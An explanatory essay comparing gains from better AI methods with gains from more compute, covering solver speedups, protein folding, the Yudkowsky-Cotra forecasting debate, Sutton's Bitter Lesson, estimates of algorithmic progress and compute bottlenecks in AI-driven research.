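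One study measured how much better algorithms have sped up optimisation programs. Linear programming finds the best plan when all costs and limits are simple sums, such as the cheapest mixture of animal feeds with enough protein. In the mixed-integer version, some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of lorries to send, which makes the problem much harder. Ho and colleagues report that Koch and colleagues (2022) compared programs from around 2001 with those of 2020 and found that better algorithms had made them 9 times faster at linear programming and 50 times faster at the mixed-integer version, while faster computers contributed a factor of 20.

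On an average problem, an old mixed-integer programming solver would need a computer about 50 times faster to match a new one. But 62% of the problems in a recent test set went from taking over 24 hours to an average of 104 seconds. That is a speed-up of more than 800 times, and the exact figure is unknown because the older times are known only to exceed 24 hours.

### Protein structure

In most of these comparisons, the older method was never given a very large amount of compute. Protein research is an exception. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. One way to study folding is to simulate the physics with a program that repeatedly calculates the forces between all the atoms and moves each atom slightly.

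Folding@home, a project that began in 2000, runs such simulations on volunteers' computers. In 2020, when more than a million people joined to study the coronavirus, its combined speed passed 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, a neural network that predicts protein structures, for about eleven days on 128 cores of its specialised chips. That training took at most 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, the total if the chips had run at their full rated speed throughout. Folding@home at its peak did that much computation in about two hours.

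AlphaFold 2 still did far better at predicting structures. In the 2020 round of CASP, a contest to predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published, its median score was 92.4 out of 100. Physics simulation has worked for small, fast-folding proteins. In 2011, researchers at D. E. Shaw Research used a special-purpose supercomputer to simulate twelve of them, with 10 to 80 amino acids each, and the simulated proteins folded into shapes close to the measured ones. But many proteins have several hundred amino acids and fold much more slowly.

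Volunteers' computers can't split one long simulation between them, because each step depends on the one before. A step covers about two millionths of a billionth of a second, so simulating a protein that takes one second to fold needs 500 trillion steps, which would take about 160 years at 100,000 steps per second. Folding@home therefore runs many short simulations and combines them statistically. The formulas used to calculate the forces are also approximate, and longer simulations don't correct their errors, much as extra simulated games didn't correct careless moves in Go.

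These figures don't show how much compute a better method is worth, because the two programs do different jobs. Folding@home mostly simulates how proteins move, often starting from a known structure, while AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape without simulating the folding. AlphaFold 2 also learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over several decades, and it looks for clues in the sequences of related proteins. A simulation uses neither, so AlphaFold 2's advantage comes partly from data that compute alone could not have supplied. The case does show that much more compute can fail to make up for a method that is badly suited to the task.

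### Which exchange rates exist

The best-measured gains from better methods come from comparing closely related ones, such as the factor of 50 for mixed-integer programs and the factor of 32 between two versions of Stockfish. The transformer's gain of 7.9 over the LSTM also comes from direct experiments, though only on tiny networks. The gain of 77 at 2017 budgets and the totals of 3,360 and 22,000 are extrapolations, and nobody has trained an LSTM with enough compute to test them.

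There are hardly any measurements of how much more compute an older method needs to match a deep network. The match between Stockfish 8 and AlphaZero comes closest, because DeepMind varied the thinking time, but the comparison left out the compute used for training. The estimates for Go programs and image kernels are projections from a few measurements. No such figure exists for word counting on a fixed collection of text.

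Researchers could measure more of these rates as Christiano proposed for chess, by giving the older method more compute until it catches up or clearly stops improving. Olympiad geometry would be a good candidate because HAGeo and AlphaGeometry can attempt the same problems and a computer can check the proofs. The result might even favour the older method.

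## Does this show that method matters more than compute?

Kosoy asked about older methods because of a dispute over forecasting. Some forecasters estimate how much compute human-level AI would need, work out when that much will be affordable, and treat the result as a rough arrival date. Yudkowsky thinks this can't work, because the compute needed depends on the method and nobody knows which methods people will have by then.

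### Why a compute trend can't give a date

Yudkowsky sets out his argument in a series of imaginary conversations with forecasters. He says the arrival of general AI depends on the compute available, on what people know about building AI, and on how much compute they would need with that knowledge. In symbols, general AI becomes possible at the first time t when

H(t) ≥ R(K(t))

where H is the available compute, K is what people know, and R is the compute that someone with that knowledge would need. H follows a fairly smooth trend. K grows, but nobody has a good way to measure it. R falls as K rises, and almost nothing is known about how steeply. The two sides should therefore cross eventually, but a graph of H doesn't show when.

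R could vary enormously. Yudkowsky suggests that if people in 1960 had been given unlimited compute, their quickest route to general AI might have been to rerun evolution, which would take around 10⁴³ operations. He thinks gradient descent has since cut the requirement by about ten orders of magnitude. At the other extreme, he imagines a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995. We can't tell from the human brain's computing speed where we are between these extremes. He points out that the brain also runs on about 20 watts, and nobody would predict that AI will arrive once a machine can draw that much power.

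His first example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated the brain's speed at 10¹³ operations per second and expected supercomputers to reach it by 2010. They reached it in 2008, without producing human-level AI. In the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, Paul Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo objected that Moravec had not predicted human-level AI for 2010. His book predicted that machines would equal humans in about forty years, or around 2028. Moravec's forecast was therefore much better than the essay suggests, though the objection doesn't affect the argument about R.

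Kosoy's questions show how sharply R can fall. If word counting were the only known way to model language, no amount of compute would produce GPT-3, so R would be infinite. With transformers, R is about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. In chess, R fell much more gradually, and one version of Stockfish could replace another given a known amount of extra compute.

Yudkowsky proposes a similar test of Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which gave 2050 as the median date for AI that transforms the world. Cotra assumed that better methods halve the compute needed for a task every two to three years. If that had always been true, he says, the methods of early 2017 should have matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with about twice its compute. The methods of 2006 should have reached professional level in Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute, and anything that neural networks did in 2021 should have been possible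 with 2006 methods and about fifty times the compute.

The measurements from language and Go suggest much larger factors. GPT-2 took roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to train. Curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to small models imply that an LSTM would have needed around 1,700 times as much to match it. Crazy Stone, a Go program with better methods than anyone had in 2006, would have needed at least 800 times as much compute to match the first AlphaGo. Both figures are extrapolations, but they would have to be too high by a factor of fifty or more to fit Yudkowsky's reading of Cotra's assumption.

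Cotra replied that she had meant what a large team of good researchers could do in a given year, if they had as much money as they wanted and two to five years to solve the task. The team could invent new methods along the way. She thought such a team could have matched AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more compute, though she didn't know how much more. On this definition, the failure of a frozen older method is little evidence against her forecast. But the definition also makes the forecast hard to test, because we can't observe what a team in 2006 would have done with unlimited money.

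### The case for watching compute

Carl Shulman accepts that compute, research labour and time all matter, but argues that compute deserves the most attention because it has changed the most. Compute has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human labour going into AI has grown by only a few. Better hardware has also caused some of the progress in software, because faster computers let researchers run more experiments and make it worthwhile to develop methods that need a lot of compute.

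Kosoy replied that this comparison conflates how good methods are with how fast they improve. Research labour determines the speed of improvement. A field with a constant number of researchers can still develop better methods every year, so slow growth in labour doesn't imply that methods contributed little.

Shulman agreed that if compute and labour always rose together, history alone couldn't separate their effects. He suggested that experiments running old and new software on old and new hardware might help. So might sudden changes in hardware, such as the end in the mid-2000s of the period when smaller transistors automatically ran faster without using more power, or the arrival of tools for general computing on graphics chips. He thought hardware and software both contributed, but that hardware usually contributed more.

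He also noted that new algorithms often work badly on old hardware, which suggests that much software progress consists of adapting to bigger machines. Charlie Steiner replied that in chess, modern Stockfish beats old engines on equal resources unless the computer is so old that it lacks the memory to load Stockfish. Other evidence is also divided. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary by the group behind Gundlach and colleagues' paper, supports Shulman. It suggests that growing compute may be driving much of what looks like progress in methods.

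Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied to Yudkowsky that most of his criticism was aimed at assumptions Cotra hadn't made, such as that the first general AI would come from the deep learning of 2020. She reasoned that once one route to general AI becomes affordable, somebody will plausibly have taken it or found a cheaper one. On this reading, her estimate is a soft upper limit on when general AI will arrive, which still holds if a better method produces it sooner.

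Yudkowsky had anticipated this. An upper limit is valid only if the compute-intensive route leads to general AI, and he doubted it did. He suspected a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for a future GPT-4. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to the GPT design, with decades of further innovation, would be a strong contender.

Events since then fit Karnofsky's guess better. GPT-6 Astra's results in research mathematics are far beyond anything GPT-4 could do. But developers have changed how they train these models since GPT-3, so nobody has tested the exact recipe that Yudkowsky doubted. Yudkowsky's essay also gave mixture-of-experts networks as an example of a technique that could upset Cotra's calculations, though he didn't really expect it to work. It did work, and later studies found that it cuts the compute needed several times over.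 He was right that new methods would keep lowering the compute requirement, but he couldn't tell which ones would.

Karnofsky also responded to the comparison with the brain's 20 watts. He said he would take forecasts based on power seriously if AI kept improving as machines used more of it, if machines were just now approaching the brain's consumption, and if no better measure were available. Compute meets these conditions much better than power does, but only for methods that keep improving with more compute. A forecaster in 2005 who plotted the performance of support vector machines against compute would have seen it soon level off.

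In 2007 the leading entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how viewers would rate films, averaged the predictions of 107 models. The team didn't train one large model instead because, according to Yudkowsky, nobody then had a standard way to get better results by putting much more compute into a model. Compute trends became useful for forecasting only after researchers found methods that could use the compute.

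### What *The Bitter Lesson* claims

People who consider compute the most important factor often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards. Sutton argues that throughout the history of AI, general methods that can use more computation have beaten methods based on human knowledge by a large margin. He describes researchers repeatedly building what they know into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first. Later the program stops improving, and an approach that relies on large amounts of search or learning overtakes it.

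In two of his examples, the method that won by using more compute was an older one that didn't use deep networks. In chess, it was Deep Blue's tree search. In speech recognition, it was hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a series of unseen states that each produce certain sounds with certain probabilities. In a 1970s competition, these models beat programs full of knowledge about words and the human vocal tract.

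*The Bitter Lesson* is therefore about which methods to choose. Sutton thinks researchers should prefer methods that keep improving as compute grows, and he names search and learning as the two that seem to do so without limit. These categories are too broad to determine what a researcher should build. Kernel machines and n-gram models both learn from data, but kernel machines can't learn their own features, and n-gram models can't detect that two differently worded passages are similar. Alpha-beta is a general search method, but in Go each extra turn of look-ahead takes too much compute. A researcher who had read the essay in 1995 would have known to avoid hand-written rules, but would still have had to find out which kind of learning to scale up.

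Michael Nielsen, a physicist and science writer, thinks Sutton's account of chess is incomplete because Deep Blue combined massive search with expert knowledge. Deep Blue judged positions by about 8,000 features, many of which came from experts who had studied the games its predecessors lost. One feature concerned a rook blocked by its own pawn. If the pawn might soon capture an enemy pawn and leave the file, the program gave the rook about half the value of an open file. Deep Blue's developers considered this feature critically important in the second game of the 1997 match.

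Nielsen also objects to the word "ultimately" in Sutton's claim that general methods are ultimately the most effective, because it could mean five years or a hundred. A researcher choosing a project needs to know which approach will win over the next five or ten years. Nielsen guesses that if somebody had tried AlphaZero's approach in 1997, Deep Blue would have beaten it easily.

Other problems don't seem to fit the lesson at all. Nielsen says human insight into algorithms has contributed far more than faster hardware to factoring large numbers. Nobody trains a neural network to serve as an operating system. He quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer as saying that in some particle physics calculations, ordinary deep learning is almost hopeless until researchers build the known symmetries into the network. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind adds that the lesson applies mostly where people's knowledge is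 weak or hard to express in mathematics.

Rezende's condition fits the evidence on older methods well. Geometry has exact rules that people can write down, and HAGeo did very well by combining them with search. Nobody can write down such rules for recognizing a cat in a photograph, and learning from large amounts of data won easily on that kind of task. Sutton himself allows some built-in structure, noting that modern vision networks still use convolution and certain symmetries.

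Language models are harder to classify. In September 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton whether they were an example of his lesson. Sutton said that they use massive computation but also take in huge amounts of human knowledge from text. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to do better eventually. If they do, language models would be another method that relied on human knowledge and was overtaken. Many people who cite his essay in favour of scaling up language models draw the opposite conclusion.

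### What follows when an older method fails

Suppose an older method couldn't match a modern system at some task on any affordable budget. Then the modern system's performance at that task required a better method, but that method may also have needed a lot of compute.

Knowing the method would not have been enough to build GPT-3 or AlphaGo in 1997. A month after Deep Blue beat Kasparov that year, the fastest supercomputer in the world was ASCI Red, which performed about 10¹² FLOP per second. Training GPT-3 on it would have taken about 10,000 years, and training AlphaGo about 60 years, even if the machine had enough memory and ran at full speed the whole time.

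The compute to train AlexNet, by contrast, already existed in 1997, at least in one place. ASCI Red could have done all the training calculations in five or six days. But the know-how and the labelled photographs didn't exist yet. So what was missing varied from one system to the next, even among neural networks.

When method and compute depend on each other like this, there is no fixed answer to which matters more. Fichte and colleagues showed this by testing old and new SAT solvers on both old and new hardware.

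| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer | Gain from the new computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 | 27 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 | 97 |
| Gain from the new solvers | 41 | 111 | |

The new computer added more than three times as many solved problems with the new solvers as with the old ones. If we average over the two possible orders of the upgrades, hardware accounts for 62 of the 138 additional solved problems and software for 76. This split is an accounting convention, and it doesn't show which someone with an old solver and an old computer should replace first, or how much the next upgrade will help.

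Much of the disagreement between Shulman and Kosoy comes from their different starting points. Shulman looks back over decades in which both methods and compute improved and asks which changed more, while Kosoy fixes the method at an early stage and asks how far compute alone could have taken it. Christiano found both patterns in chess, depending on the level of play he asked about.

The argument is even weaker when extended to future methods. Even if better methods have reduced the compute needed for many tasks, the next one may not reduce it much, or may be useful only to people with more compute than before. The transformer's advantage grows with scale, so it made large compute budgets more valuable, and developers responded by spending more.

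### How much the forecasts depend on method

Cotra's forecast needed a figure for how fast methods improve, and researchers still disagree about it. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, lists three similar estimates. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency improves about fourfold a year, and another paper by Gundlach and colleagues estimates about threefold.

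MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives much higher figures. It finds that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on how one combines the data. For the following year, its author expected a factor of about 20, with an 80% chance that it would be between 2 and 200.

The table shows how much less compute a task would need after five years if each rate continued.

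| Estimate | Rate | Reduction after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption (2020) | halves every 2.5 years | 4 times |
| Epoch AI | halves every 8 months | about 180 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 3 times a year | about 240 times |
| Amodei | 4 times a year | about 1,000 times |
| MIRI, lower figure | 16 times a year | about 1 million times |
| MIRI, higher figure | 60 times a year | about 800 million times |

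These rates don't all measure the same thing, and nobody should expect the highest to last for five years. Still, the range covers more than eight orders of magnitude. If training compute grew fivefold a year, it would increase about 3,000 times over the same period. Nearly all progress over those five years would then come from compute on Cotra's assumption, but most would come from methods on the higher estimates. Yudkowsky's complaint that the relation between knowledge and compute is unknown is therefore still a strong one, even though researchers now have far more data about it than in 2021.

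The estimates also come from years when compute was growing fast. If gains from better methods depend on using more compute, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the rate of those gains would fall if compute stopped growing. Forethought regards this as weak evidence against assuming that past rates will continue, and as moderate evidence that policies to limit progress in methods won't work unless they also limit compute.

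### Could a new method need far less compute?

Byrnes expects a new method to need far less compute than AI uses today. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models will never be able to do everything that people can, such as building a company from nothing to a billion dollars a year in revenue without help. He expects a different kind of learning algorithm to do this. He guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to run it at human level and speed, and even to train it from scratch, with a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022.

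A thousandth of GPT-4's training compute is about 2 × 10²² FLOP. That is a fifteenth of GPT-3's training compute and about 1/24,000 of Grok 4's. At 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a reasonable speed for a good gaming card, the training would take six or seven years, or less with a faster card or a method that needed less compute.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. He describes the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in the human genome, and it hasn't changed much since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet the same design let humans learn to farm, do science and build rockets, none of which evolution had prepared them for. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about how the cortex works but can't build a program that does what it does. Byrnes concludes that an important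 learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

He made the numerical case in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021). One estimate puts the brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a person grows up on

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

This would have cost about $10 million in 2019. Cotra considered the same figure but gave it only 5% of the weight in her forecast. She assumed that a computer would probably need about a thousand times as much, because neural networks already needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. She also thought that if $10 million were enough, some rich company would already have succeeded.

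Byrnes answered that companies can't run an algorithm nobody has discovered, however little it would cost to run. He also thought that a computer should need less compute than the estimate for the brain, because that estimate is for imitating neurons one by one. For example, some circuits of about thirty neurons only produce a regular rhythm, and a program can replace such a circuit with one line, y = sin(ωt + φ). In that essay he only explored what would follow if the brain used a fundamentally different algorithm that people could eventually understand, and he said he didn't exactly believe these assumptions.

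The brain is good evidence that a method exists that needs much less data, and perhaps less compute, than today's training, but it is weaker evidence that people will find that method soon. One reader of Byrnes's 2025 essay pointed out in reply that neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't identified the brain's core algorithm, if it has one. Byrnes compares the search to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that remains unproved despite a $1 million prize but may still have an elegant proof. He also mentions wheeled suitcases, which people could have invented long before they did. These examples show that a valuable idea can remain undiscovered for a long time, but they give no reason to expect its discovery in any particular decade.

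Another commenter thought a breakthrough had become more likely because training runs the size of a human lifetime were now fairly cheap. Researchers may need a lot of compute to find a method even if the finished version could run on one graphics card, because they may have to try many wrong versions first, and some may look promising only after a long run. Evolution is the extreme case. Cotra estimates that it used 10⁴¹ FLOP to produce a brain that learns with 10²⁴.

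The history of older methods partly supports Byrnes. Better methods greatly reduced the compute needed for poker and chess, as Pluribus and Stockfish 8 showed. But these programs each play one game with known rules. For general language ability, the biggest known improvements help most with large amounts of compute, whereas Byrnes expects one that works extremely well with little. He replies that curves for existing methods give no evidence about a very different one. That is true, so his estimate depends almost entirely on evidence from the brain.

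Byrnes expects that if he is right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such a system, and governments would gain little from monitoring the giant data centres. He also thinks it might take at most about thirty person-years of research to get from the first impressive results to AI far beyond human ability.

### Does research itself run short of compute?

If AI systems take over AI research, the number of researchers could grow much faster than the number of chips. Whether progress would then speed up depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, cites an Epoch AI finding that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Laboratories evidently find it worth spending heavily to test ideas, even when good researchers can judge them in advance.

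Economists often describe such a trade-off with a formula like

output = (½·Lᵖ + ½·Eᵖ)^(1/p)

where L is research labour, E is compute for experiments, and p describes how easily one replaces the other. Suppose both start at 1 and AI researchers raise L to 100 while E stays the same. If p is ½, output rises about thirtyfold. If p is −1, output doesn't even double, and no amount of extra labour would more than double it. The researchers would have plenty of ideas and would spend most of their time waiting for results.

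In 2025, two of Cunningham's co-authors, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to try to measure which case is closer to reality. Their basic analysis found that labour could replace compute fairly easily. When they accounted for testing an idea at the frontier taking more compute as frontier models grow, they found that it couldn't. They had data from only four companies, so they couldn't settle the question.

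The choice between these analyses depends on whether small experiments can show which changes will help at large scale. Researchers can reliably test a change on a tiny model if it helps equally at every scale, but a small test will miss a change whose advantage appears only at large compute budgets. For example, comparing word counting with neural translation on a million words would have missed the advantage of neural translation. Most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured came from a few of these scale-dependent changes, so a laboratory with millions of AI researchers and no additional chips could quickly find many small improvements and still overlook a change as important as the transformer.

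Researchers can sometimes get around this by training a series of small models and extrapolating from the results. Gundlach and colleagues found this way that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, without training a large model. AI researchers might become very good at such extrapolation. If Byrnes is right about a method that shows its strength on one graphics card, the problem would mostly disappear, because every test would need little compute. Forethought therefore thinks that scale-dependent methods can support an argument for or against a rapid acceleration driven by software alone, depending on one's other assumptions.
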